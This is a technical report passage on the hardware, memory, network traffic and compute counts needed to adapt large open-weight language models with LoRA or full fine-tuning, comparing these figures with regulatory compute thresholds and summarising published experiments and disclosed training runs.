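*MegaTrain* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) moves everything to ordinary memory and uses the AI chip only for computation. The system copies weights to the chip one layer at a time, loading the next layer while the current one runs, and discards each layer's weights after use. During the backward pass, the chip sends gradients back to ordinary memory and the main processor runs Adam. With a single H200 and 1.5 TB of ordinary memory, the system trained models of up to 120 billion parameters. It omits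 the precise copy of each weight, so it needs only 12 bytes per parameter. For the largest model that is 1.44 TB, nearly all of the ordinary memory. *Horizon-LM* (2026) reports the same limit on the same hardware.

Copying the weights takes the same time whatever the batch size, so a large batch can hide most of the delay. On a GH200, a processor with one AI chip and 480 GB of ordinary memory, Yuan and colleagues sustained over 250 × 10¹² operations per second with a 32-billion-parameter model. A chip that kept up this speed on the 70.6-billion-parameter example would process 100 million tokens in about two days. In tests on mathematics problems with 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of that of standard methods.

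Gaming hardware is slower but still usable. On an RTX 3090, a gaming card with 24 GB of memory, Yuan and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model at 341 tokens per second, or 100 million tokens in about three and a half days. KVCache-AI's *KTransformers Fine-Tuning × LLaMA-Factory Integration* describes LoRA on DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. The experts stayed in ordinary memory and ran on the main processor, while two 48 GB RTX 4090 cards handled the rest. The run used about 70 GB on the cards and 1.2 to 1.3 TB of ordinary memory, close to the 1.34 TB that 16-bit weights should need.

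Its speed was only 40 tokens per second, so a run of 100 million tokens would have taken 29 days, and a run of a million about seven hours. The datasets in KVCache-AI's tests had at most 20,000 examples. noze's *KTransformers* cites a more recent figure of about 3.7 training iterations per second on four RTX 4090 cards, so the 40 tokens per second may be out of date.

Ordinary memory also helps with full fine-tuning of the largest models, though they still need more than one server. Feng and Bertoncini describe how their company, Applied Compute, trains Kimi K3, the 2.8-trillion-parameter successor to Kimi K2. They keep 16-bit weights on the chips, and these alone would fill more than two and a half B300 nodes. They keep a 32-bit copy of the weights and two 16-bit Adam averages in ordinary memory. Together, these take 10 bytes per parameter, or 28 TB, which is also the size they give for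 a saved checkpoint. Saving a checkpoint to a shared file system at 5 to 6 GB/s would take 75 to 90 minutes.

### Traffic between nodes

LoRA reduces network traffic because nodes only have to average gradients for the parameters that change. The two thin matrices that LoRA adds to a matrix with d_in columns and d_out rows have r(d_in + d_out) parameters in total. Each layer of the example model has seven matrices:

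| Matrices in one layer | Size | Sum of d_in + d_out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (attention queries and output) | 8,192 × 8,192 | 32,768 |
| 2 (attention keys and values) | 8,192 × 1,024 | 18,432 |
| 3 (feed-forward) | 8,192 × 28,672 | 110,592 |
| Total | | 161,792 |

Multiplying 161,792 by rank 16 and 80 layers gives 207 million LoRA parameters, about 0.3% of the model. If the nodes exchange gradients at 4 bytes per value, they average 0.83 GB of gradients in each averaging step with LoRA and 282 GB with full fine-tuning.

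How much each node sends depends on how the nodes average their gradients. In the common ring method, nodes pass pieces of the gradient around a circle, and each of N nodes sends and receives 2(N − 1)/N times the size of the gradient (*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning*). This factor is 1 for two nodes and 1.75 for eight, and it never reaches 2.

The computation in a full fine-tuning step takes about 35 seconds. Full fine-tuning needs about 6 operations per parameter per token, so a step of 262,144 tokens takes 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations, and an H100 node at 40% of its maximum performs 3.2 × 10¹⁵ per second. LoRA needs only about 4 operations per parameter per token, which shortens the step to about 23 seconds. This table compares two nodes on networks of different speeds:

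| Network speed per node | LoRA exchange | Full fine-tuning exchange |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 6.6 seconds | 38 minutes |
| 10 Gbit/s | 0.7 seconds | 226 seconds |
| 100 Gbit/s | 0.07 seconds | 23 seconds |
| 400 Gbit/s | 0.02 seconds | 5.6 seconds |

At 10 Gbit/s, the exchange adds about 3% to a LoRA step. With full fine-tuning, the chips would be idle 87% of the time if they did not compute during the exchange. At 100 Gbit/s, which was still too slow to count under the executive order, full fine-tuning becomes practical too, because the exchange takes less time than the computation.

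A developer with a slow network can also exchange gradients less often by processing more tokens per step. With eight times as many tokens per step, the computation would take 281 seconds and the full exchange would still take 226. But two nodes training on 100 million tokens would then make only 24 updates instead of about 190, which may be too few for the model to learn well.

Dividing the model by layers avoids the problem without changing the number of updates. Two H100 nodes could each hold 40 layers of the example model, along with the gradients and optimiser state for those layers, so neither needs the gradients for the other's layers. The first node sends its output for each token to the second, which later sends back a gradient of the same size. For 262,144 tokens, that is 4.3 GB in each direction, which takes 3.4 seconds at 10 Gbit/s. The nodes can work on different sequences at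 the same time, so with 64 sequences per step they are rarely idle.

Tensor parallelism, which splits individual matrices, works badly between nodes. With the usual four exchanges per layer, the same step would move about 1.4 TB and take 18 minutes at 10 Gbit/s. A slow network limits how a developer can split a model, but a developer can usually find a split that works for an adaptation run. This is harder for full fine-tuning of a trillion-parameter model, because the state would occupy 26 H100 nodes and each node would have few sequences to work on at once.

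### Operations and node-years

Of the 6 operations per parameter per token, the forward pass uses 2, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass uses 2 more to carry gradients back through the layer and another 2 to compute the gradient for the weight itself. LoRA skips this last step for the frozen weights, so it needs only about 4. For 100 million tokens, full fine-tuning of the example model takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 3.7 hours on an H100 node with enough memory. LoRA takes about 2.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or 2.5 hours.

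Measured speeds confirm both operation counts. Dividing NVIDIA's operations per second by its tokens per second gives about 4 operations per parameter per token for LoRA and 6 for full fine-tuning. NVIDIA's *25.04 performance summary* lists 2,621 tokens per second per chip for LoRA on Llama 3 70B with eight H100s, which would process 100 million tokens in 80 minutes. This is faster than the LoRA estimate, mainly because NVIDIA appears to have used 8-bit arithmetic, which runs twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic on an H100. Halving the estimate to account for this gives 75 minutes.

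NVIDIA's full fine-tuning runs used four H100 nodes (32 GPUs) rather than the minimum of two. NVIDIA's *24.12 performance summary* gives 3.12 minutes for 10 million tokens on Llama 3 70B, so 100 million would take about half an hour. At the speed in NVIDIA's *performance summary*, 32 of the newer GB200 chips would take about 12 minutes. LoRA on Llama 3 405B also ran on 32 H100s and would process 100 million tokens in an hour and three quarters.

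An H100 node that runs all year at 40% of its maximum speed performs about 10²³ FLOP:

8 chips × 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 0.4 × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 10²³ FLOP

This amount, a node-year, is a convenient unit for comparing small clusters with legal thresholds. A node-year of fine-tuning would train the example model on about 240 billion tokens, 2,400 times as many as the 100-million-token run.

| Compute | Rule or proposal | One H100 node | Eight H100 nodes |
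|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 × 10²² FLOP | EU test for modifying an ordinary general-purpose model whose training compute is unknown | 4 months | 15 days |
| 10²³ FLOP | MIRI ceiling on post-training | 1 year | 6.5 weeks |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | The same EU test for a model with systemic risk | 33 years | 4 years |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | EU presumption of systemic risk | 100 years | 12.5 years |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | SB 53 and the revoked executive order | 1,000 years | 125 years |

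Meta trained Llama 3.1 70B on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the EU's one-third test, a company that modified it would have to use 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 21 node-years, to become the provider of a new model. That is 50,000 times the compute of a 100-million-token run. Under a rule that adds up all training, such a run would increase the model's total by less than a thousandth of one percent.

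Newer chips shorten these times, but not enough to make the highest thresholds practical to reach. NVIDIA completed the MLPerf fine-tuning test in just over 28 minutes with eight H100s and 24.7 minutes with eight H200s. NVIDIA's *AI Training* lists 11.2 minutes for eight B200s, and NVIDIA later finished the test in 0.4 minutes with 512 GB300s. Even a node three times as fast as an H100 node would need more than 300 years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP.

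Cluster thresholds are based on maximum speed rather than total operations. One H100 node has a maximum of 7.9 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, about 12,600 times below the executive order's threshold of 10²⁰. Eight nodes are about 1,600 times below it. Counting 4-bit operations would narrow the gap. AMD lists 10.1 × 10¹⁵ of these per second for one MI355X, but an eight-chip node would still be about 1,200 times below the threshold.

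A single server could exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents. A B200 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16-bit arithmetic, so a server with eight B200s equals about 18 H100s and would come under monitoring if inspectors counted equivalents by that speed.

### Long contexts and mixture-of-experts models

The figure of 6 operations per parameter leaves out most of the computation in attention, the part of the model that compares each token with the others in its sequence. Yuan and colleagues add 12LHT² operations for each sequence, where L is the number of layers, H the length of the list of numbers that represents each token and T the number of tokens. In the example, this adds about 8% to the original estimate at 4,096 tokens per sequence and doubles it at roughly 54,000. With sequences of 131,072 tokens, a 100-million-token run would take about 3.4 times as long, or nearly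 13 hours on an H100 node, and the saved activations for one sequence would take 172 GB.

In Yuan and colleagues' tests of a 7-billion-parameter model, training speed fell from about 6,000 tokens per second with 1,000-token sequences to 600 with 512,000-token sequences. Inefficient code can also add memory use that can't be predicted from the parameter count. Feng and Bertoncini found that the standard version of one small function in Kimi K3 saved six full-precision copies of its data, which took over 100 GB per chip for about 100,000 tokens. They rewrote the function to save only its input and recovered about 90 GB.

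Mixture-of-experts models need less computation than their size suggests, because each token uses only some of their parameters. Kimi K2 has 32.6 billion active parameters and needs 6 operations per token for each, or 2.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for 100 million tokens. This is less than half of what Llama 3.1 70B needs, although Kimi K2 takes about 15 times as much memory. A rule based on training operations would therefore treat adapting Kimi K2 as a smaller run than adapting Llama 3.1 70B.

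These models can also generate heavy network traffic. If a layer's experts sit on different nodes, tokens must travel between them in every layer. Kimi K2 sends each token to eight experts in each of 60 layers. In the worst case, a node would therefore send about 7 TB in a step of 262,144 tokens, which would take over an hour and a half at 10 Gbit/s. A developer can avoid this by keeping all of a layer's experts on the same node. One layer of Kimi K2 takes about 34 GB at 16 bits, so it fits on one node.

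### Generating answers and training data

RL post-training departs furthest from the simple estimate because the model has to generate its own training data one token at a time. According to PyTorch, memory speed limits generation, while computing speed limits training. To generate one token of one answer, the chips have to read all the weights that the token uses, which is 141 GB for the example model. A node of eight H200s can read 38 TB per second in total, so if it generated one answer at a time, it could produce at most about 270 tokens per second and would use around 0.5% of its computing speed.

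Generating many answers at once uses the chips more efficiently, because each read of the weights serves all of them. Storing the weights at 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the time for each read to a quarter and can also keep generation within one node. LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* (2026) describes single-node generation with models of about 1 TB, which removes the network between nodes as a bottleneck.

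LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) describes running 60 steps of reinforcement learning with LoRA on Kimi K3 in 12 hours. The run used 64 GB300 chips, fewer than the 72 in one rack. The training and generation software ran alternately because the chips' memory could not hold both at once. After each step, the training software sent only the LoRA matrices to the generation software, and the 4-bit base model stayed in place.

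Each step used 64 answers of up to 4,096 tokens, or at most 262,144 tokens. Feng and Bertoncini give 104 billion active parameters for Kimi K3. At 6 operations per parameter per token for training and 2 for generation, a step needs at most about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which 64 GB300s could perform in three or four seconds at 40% of their maximum speed. The steps actually took 12 minutes each, including occasional tests of the model. Small batches and slow generation are likely reasons for the difference, and LMSYS may not have tuned the system much, since it published the results on the model's release day.

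The run would therefore look tiny under a rule that counts operations, at around 10¹⁹ FLOP, but it occupied 64 of NVIDIA's fastest chips for half a day. Larger RL runs can need more than a small cluster. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training open models, used 28 H200 nodes (224 chips) to train GLM-5 on programming tasks with RL. Each batch had 256 attempts of up to 131,000 tokens each, and a step took less than five minutes.

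Distillation can hide computation from an inspector who looks only at the cluster that trains the student. If Llama 3.1 405B writes 100 million tokens of training data, generating them takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, twice as much as full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter student on them. A developer who keeps only the best of every eight answers needs eight times as much for generation, 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The teacher may run on a cloud company's machines, in which case neither the student's cluster nor its training log would contain a record of this work. The EU includes the generation of synthetic data in its compute total, but the inspector would count only the 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP used to train the student.

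## Experiments comparing cheap adaptation with full fine-tuning

LoRA generally matches full fine-tuning on training sets of up to about 100 million tokens of questions and answers, if its rank is high enough. In most experiments it also matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics, sometimes with very few trained parameters. It falls clearly behind when developers continue a model's pretraining on many billions of tokens of new text. Nearly all of these results come from models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, so they are weaker evidence about the largest open-weight models.

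The original LoRA and QLoRA papers reported that their methods matched or beat full fine-tuning, but on fairly easy tasks such as text classification and chat. Other researchers later found that full fine-tuning did better on harder tasks such as writing code.

### Code and mathematics on Llama 2 7B

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) compared full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B with LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256, applied to every matrix in every layer. The learning rate controls how far each training step moves the parameters, and a poor choice can spoil the results of either method, so they tried a range of rates for each.

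For continued pretraining, they used up to 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. For instruction fine-tuning, they used 73 million tokens of programming questions and answers or 103 million tokens of mathematics problems with solutions, and went through the data up to 16 times. They tested programming on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python tasks with automatic checks, and mathematics on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. These are the best scores for each method:

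| Training | LoRA, rank 256 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining, code | 22.4% | 26.3% |
| Continued pretraining, mathematics | 20.3% | 29.3% |
| Instruction fine-tuning, code | 49.8% | 49.7% |
| Instruction fine-tuning, mathematics | 63.4% | 64.2% |

In continued pretraining, full fine-tuning scored 21.8% on code and 22.4% on mathematics after 4 billion tokens. LoRA needed 16 to 20 billion tokens to reach similar scores. Although LoRA uses a third less computation per token, it needed roughly three times as much in total.

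Lower ranks were enough for mathematics but not for code. After four passes through the instruction data, rank 64 scored 62.4% on mathematics, close to full fine-tuning. On code, rank 64 scored 41.7% and rank 16 scored only 35.8%. Biderman and colleagues suggest this is because English word problems are closer than code to the model's pretraining data. They also found that the changes full fine-tuning made to the matrices had ranks 10 to 100 times higher than people usually choose for LoRA. This counts against Hu and colleagues' hypothesis that the necessary change has low rank, at least for these tasks.

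LoRA matched full fine-tuning in chat quality on a broader mix of instructions and conversations, even at lower ranks. It also did less damage to the model's other abilities. After training on 20 billion tokens of code, the LoRA model at rank 256 averaged 61.7% on three tests of common sense and school science, compared with 54.5% for full fine-tuning.

### Side effects of LoRA

Two models with the same test score can differ internally. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) looked for such differences using singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into a set of directions, each with a strength. They compared the strongest directions in each fine-tuned matrix with those in the original. They called a strong direction an intruder dimension if it had little similarity to any original direction.

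LoRA versions of Llama 2 7B and of RoBERTa, a much smaller language model, had many intruder dimensions, while fully fine-tuned versions had almost none. In a version of Llama 2 7B trained on mathematics, cutting the top intruder dimension in each matrix to 30% of its strength lowered test accuracy by 0.1% and undid a third of the forgetting. The intruder dimensions were therefore harming the model's older abilities and adding little to its mathematical ability.

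Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in a row, merging each LoRA update into the model before starting the next. The LoRA versions lost earlier skills faster than the fully fine-tuned one. After a single task, LoRA usually caused less forgetting than full fine-tuning, except at high learning rates, so developers who adapt a model only once have less reason to worry. Developers with several tasks can keep a separate set of LoRA matrices for each.

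### Conditions for equal performance

Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret*, from September 2025, argued that LoRA can match full fine-tuning in most post-training. The company trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models on an instruction-following dataset and a reasoning dataset, with LoRA ranks from 1 to 512. It measured loss, the model's error in predicting the next token, instead of test scores. At high ranks, loss fell as fast as in full fine-tuning. At lower ranks, it fell as fast at first but then more slowly, and the lower the rank, the earlier this slowdown began.

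LoRA performed this well only under certain conditions:

- It needed a learning rate about ten times as high as full fine-tuning.
- It had to include the feed-forward matrices, which hold most of a model's parameters. LoRA on the attention matrices alone did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward matrices alone, even with about the same number of trained parameters.
- In some cases it needed small batches. Large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and a higher rank did not help.

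The batch limit is seldom a problem even on a slow network, because LoRA's gradients are small enough to exchange often.

Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* explains how to reproduce the experiments with the company's own training software. Such instructions matter because LoRA is more sensitive than full fine-tuning to training settings, especially the learning rate, according to research cited in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026). This sensitivity may explain some of the conflicting results.

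### How much an adapter can store

Thinking Machines Lab explains its results in terms of capacity. The matrices that LoRA adds, known together as an adapter, can match full fine-tuning as long as they have room for the information in the training data. Earlier research suggests that a neural network can store about 2 bits per parameter. A token of typical training text carries about 1 bit, because a language model's loss is usually around 0.69 in natural-logarithm units, and 0.69/ln 2 ≈ 1. An adapter should therefore have enough room if

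2 × (number of adapter parameters) ≥ number of training tokens

The estimate of 1 bit per token is an upper bound, since a model would need that much to memorise the text completely. Learning a skill from the text should take less.

Biderman and colleagues' experiments offer a rough check. For Llama 2 7B, each unit of rank adds about 2.5 million parameters:

| Rank | Adapter parameters | Capacity at 2 bits each |
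|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 million | 80 million bits |
| 64 | 160 million | 320 million bits |
| 256 | 640 million | 1.3 billion bits |

Twenty billion tokens of code are about 16 times what the rank-256 adapter can hold, so the capacity estimate correctly predicts that LoRA would fall behind in continued pretraining. It also predicts that rank 256 would be enough for instruction fine-tuning. But it does not explain why rank 64 fell well behind on code, even though that adapter could hold more than four times the dataset's 73 million tokens. Thinking Machines Lab acknowledges that enough capacity does not guarantee efficient learning and that it cannot yet make accurate forecasts.

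In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) measured capacity directly by training models on random sequences, which contain no pattern to learn. The sequences had 64 tokens drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each held 704 bits. If a trained model could encode a sequence in fewer bits, it must have stored the difference.

On a model with 2.2 million parameters, full fine-tuning stored 3.95 bits per parameter, while LoRA stored between 2.0 and 3.4, depending on the rank and which matrices it changed. Adapters on the feed-forward matrices stored about 1.5 times as much as attention adapters of similar size, which fits the advice from Thinking Machines Lab. Rank-1 adapters on Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters stored 2.0 to 2.5 bits per parameter. These figures support the estimate of 2 bits, but they may be too low because the adapters were still storing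 more when training stopped. Tan and colleagues did not test larger models.

Increasing an adapter's capacity takes little extra memory. For Llama 3.1 70B, a rank-16 adapter has 207 million parameters and could hold about 414 million bits, four times what a run of 100 million tokens would need. A rank-256 adapter could hold about 6.6 billion bits. Its weights, gradients and optimiser state would take 53 GB on top of the 141 GB of frozen weights, and the total fits easily on one H100 node.

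Tests on more realistic data show a similar pattern. The AI infrastructure company Baseten (2025) compared LoRA and full fine-tuning on writing clinical notes, with about 5,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens per example. With 30,000 examples, LoRA matched full fine-tuning at rank 8 and above but did worse at ranks 1 and 4. *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) also reports that an adapter's capacity for new knowledge is finite and grows with rank. It found that low ranks can store more per parameter, whereas Tan and colleagues found the opposite.

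LoRA can even match full fine-tuning in continued pretraining. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) updates the knowledge of Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, and tests it with questions about events before and after its original training data ended. The smallest adapters did slightly worse than full fine-tuning, and larger ones matched or slightly beat it. This is consistent with Biderman and colleagues' results if the new text contained no more information than the larger adapters could store.

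### Reinforcement learning at low rank

By the same reasoning, reinforcement learning needs very little capacity. In the usual methods, the only new information is the grader's score, which is about 1 bit for an answer marked right or wrong, however long the answer is. In one experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which gives at most 320,000 bits. Even a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has about 3 million parameters. The company calculates that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned from 5.3 million answers, and predicts that low-rank LoRA could reproduce that model's results.

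In Thinking Machines Lab's reinforcement learning experiments on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset, LoRA on Llama 3.1 8B reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, even at rank 1. The company chose a Llama model because the pretraining data for recent Qwen models included material meant to improve their mathematics, which makes it harder to tell what reinforcement learning added. It then trained Qwen3 8B on a larger and harder set of problems, and LoRA and full fine-tuning again gave almost identical results. *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which LoRA matched or slightly beat full fine-tuning for training a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on human preferences.

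Tan and colleagues tested the capacity argument by training the same rank-4 adapter on three-digit addition, once with supervised fine-tuning and once with reinforcement learning. Both methods reached about the same accuracy, but the supervised adapter stored about 193 bits specific to its training examples and the reinforcement-learning adapter about 57. They also put secret two-digit codes into a different training set. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92% of the information in these codes. Reinforcement learning stored none, because the model hardly ever guessed a code correctly and so almost never earned a reward. A developer who wants to add new facts to a model therefore needs supervised training or continued pretraining, and enough adapter capacity to hold them.

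Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, reached a less favourable conclusion about LoRA. They used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek on mathematics and averaged its scores on six tests:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 40.5% |
| LoRA, rank 1 | 40.5% |
| LoRA, rank 32 | 42.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 44.9% |
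| DoRA | 46.6% |

The comparison may have been unfair to LoRA, because every method used the same learning rate. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA works best at ten times the rate for full fine-tuning, but in a separate check on LoRA, Yin and colleagues tried only lower rates. The gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning was also only slightly larger than the effect of switching to a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, which lowered the rank-32 LoRA score by 2 points.

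The best method in the table, DoRA, is a variant of LoRA that learns the size and direction of each weight change separately. Like LoRA, it leaves the base model frozen, so its hardware needs are similar. Even if standard LoRA falls short, developers may be able to do better without switching to full fine-tuning. Yin and colleagues also tested LoRA and DoRA on a 7-billion-parameter model, where the methods scored 54.8% and 55.0%, but reported no result for full fine-tuning.

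High ranks can cause trouble in reinforcement learning. In *Structure Over Scale* (2026), Qwen3 8B performed steadily at ranks from 1 to 64 but collapsed somewhere between 64 and 128. The experiment used a single random seed, so the exact point may not be reliable. Avoiding the problem does not require a larger cluster, since low ranks also need fewer computing resources.

### Reasoning with very small adapters

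In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning with LoRA to train the same 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on two NVIDIA L40S chips, which rented for about $1 an hour each. Their best version answered 43.3% of the questions on the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics competition, up from 23.3% before this training. Training and testing that version cost $9, and all the experiments in the paper cost $526.

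Wang and colleagues retested five models that other groups had made from the same base model by training all its parameters. Two of these scored 36.7% and 43.3% on the same AIME questions, and the other three scored 26.7%. The AIME has only 30 questions, so the gain from 23.3% to 43.3% means 13 correct answers instead of 7. Picking the best of several saved versions also tends to make a method look better than it is.

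Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, reduced the adapter much further. Even at rank 1, a LoRA adapter usually has millions of parameters. Their method, TinyLoRA, starts from the strongest directions in each matrix, W ≈ UΣVᵀ, and makes the change

W′ = W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

The matrices P are small, random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v, which all the model's weight matrices can share. With u = 13, the whole update is 13 numbers, or 26 bytes.

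The table shows some of Morris and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5 7B after reinforcement learning on difficult mathematics problems. They took the scores for no training and full fine-tuning from an earlier paper.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | 2024 AIME | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2% | 3.3% | 40.3% |
| 13 | 91.8% | 16.0% | 50.1% |
| 196 | 92.2% | 16.7% | 53.2% |
| 100,352 | 92.8% | 16.7% | 54.6% |
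| 7.6 billion (full fine-tuning) | 91.7% | 20.0% | 55.2% |

On these averages, training 13 parameters gave about two thirds of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training 196 gave 87%. For a version of Qwen2.5 7B specialised in mathematics, 196 parameters gave only 29% of the improvement and about 100,000 gave 80%. Llama models typically needed ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well. Morris and colleagues suggest that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems, and that a tiny update may mainly change the model's style, for example by making its solutions longer.

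The method was much less effective with supervised fine-tuning. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, reinforcement learning with 13 parameters reached 91%, while supervised fine-tuning reached 83%. Morris and colleagues put the untrained model at 76% for this experiment, but their table gives 88.2%. The improvement from 13 parameters on GSM8K is therefore either 15 points or less than 4, depending on which starting score is used.

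A tiny adapter almost eliminates the network traffic between copies of the model, though it does not reduce the compute needed to generate answers. Nodes that each hold a full copy could exchange 13 numbers per step over an ordinary internet connection. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes another approach, which uses Bayesian optimisation to search for good TinyLoRA values. This method chooses what to try next based on the scores of earlier attempts.

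### When full fine-tuning needs a larger cluster

Having a large body of new text is the clearest reason to choose full fine-tuning, but training on it doesn't always require a large cluster. Full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B on 20 billion tokens takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, or three days on one H100 node. The weights, gradients and optimiser state take up about 108 GB, a sixth of the node's memory. Training Llama 3.1 70B on the same amount of text would take just over two weeks on two H100 nodes.

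The limit becomes serious with the largest models, such as Kimi K2, which would fill a small cluster, even one built from B300 nodes. A developer with less hardware could use LoRA at a high rank and accept slower learning, or start from a smaller base model.

### Limits of benchmark comparisons

Small differences between training methods can be hard to separate from differences in how the models were tested. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 23.3% on the 2024 AIME for the DeepSeek model before further training. Yin and colleagues reported 32.4% for the same model and questions, averaged over 32 attempts at each question. This 9.1-point gap is larger than most differences between training methods in either paper.

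Equal scores can also hide differences in ability. On GSM8K, training 13 parameters worked as well as full fine-tuning, but both scored above 90%, which left little room for a difference. On code, Biderman and colleagues found almost the same HumanEval score for rank-256 LoRA and full fine-tuning. In a more sensitive test that allowed several attempts at each problem, full fine-tuning did better when the model had fewer than 64 attempts.

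Most of the tests cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Morris and colleagues caution that their results may not extend to other fields, such as science or creative writing. They trained models with up to about 8 billion parameters and found that larger models needed fewer trained parameters to get close to full fine-tuning. They suggest that this trend could continue to models with trillions of parameters.

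## Disclosed training runs and the spread of adapted models

Developers have made capable reasoning models on one or two servers for a few hundred dollars or less, usually by training on answers generated by a much larger model. The strongest adapted models they have described took hundreds of chips and weeks of work. Those chips need not all be in one place, because machines with ordinary internet connections can generate the answers used in RL post-training. Nearly all of this evidence comes from developers' accounts of their own runs.

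### Small runs

In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, or about seven chip-hours. That would cost a few tens of dollars at typical cloud prices, according to *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026).

The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. OpenAI's o1-preview, released a few months earlier, had scored 44.6%. The model's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry, rose less, from 49.0% to 56.6%, well below o1-preview's 73.3%.

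Muennighoff and colleagues raised the AIME score further, to 56.7%, with a method they call budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the software prevents it and adds the word "Wait", which often makes the model check its work. The software can also cut the reasoning off at a set length. Muennighoff and colleagues presented the resulting curve, in which accuracy rises with reasoning length, as a replication of o1's behaviour.

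*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) disputes this. It found that the curve comes largely from the cut-offs, which lower the score of a model that would otherwise have reasoned for longer. Models trained with large-scale RL learn to reason for longer by themselves and exceed their earlier best scores. This suggests that seven chip-hours did not reproduce everything that RL gave o1. The rise from 26.7% to 50.0% came from fine-tuning alone, so Wu's criticism does not affect it.

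Sky-T1, from the NovaSky group at the University of California, Berkeley, started from the same Qwen model and used 17,000 examples. Its developers reported that training took 19 hours on eight H100s and cost about $450. It scored 43.3% on the AIME, lower than s1's score without budget forcing, although its training used about 20 times as much chip time.

Small RL runs tend to take longer than small supervised ones. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the costs of several. DeepScaleR, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, took 3,800 chip-hours on A100s and cost about $4,500. The same run would take about 20 days on one eight-chip server. Open-RS3 took only 96 chip-hours on the A40, a slower and cheaper chip. Another group used 32 H100s for around two days to train a 4-billion-parameter model.

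Some RL experiments from 2026 used even less hardware. *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations* (2026) describes training 4-billion-parameter models to summarise their own reasoning. Two H100s did the training and a third ran the model that scored the summaries. Each 80-step run used 14.6 to 18.0 chip-hours, so it finished in about six hours or less. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes training a 3-billion-parameter model on a slice of a single H100 with 47 GB of its memory, in runs that took between 20 hours and three days. These are narrow research projects on small models, so they show how little hardware RL can run on, but not that such a run can produce a strong general model.

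### Distilled data as a hidden input

The chip-hours for s1 don't include most of the work behind its 1,000 examples. Muennighoff and colleagues first collected 59,029 questions and used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking to write reasoning and an answer for each. They ran two Qwen models on the questions, used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the attempts, and removed questions that either model could solve. They then picked questions from a range of subjects, favouring those with long reasoning.

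Choosing 1,000 of the examples at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered the AIME score by around 30% on average. Training on all 59,000 did not substantially improve on the selected 1,000. The 26-minute run therefore depended on a search through almost 60 times as much data, and on Gemini, a teacher model that Google had already built. Gemini scored 60.0% on the AIME, close to the student model's score.

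The s1 training examples did not have to be correct. The grader accepted only 53.6% of the answers in the final set, and Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted the model to learn how to reason through a problem. *Deep Learning for Physicists* connects s1 with the "superficial alignment hypothesis", the idea that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining and that later training mainly teaches it how to present them. If that is right, a run like s1 is cheap because the base model's developer has already paid for the pretraining that produced the ability.

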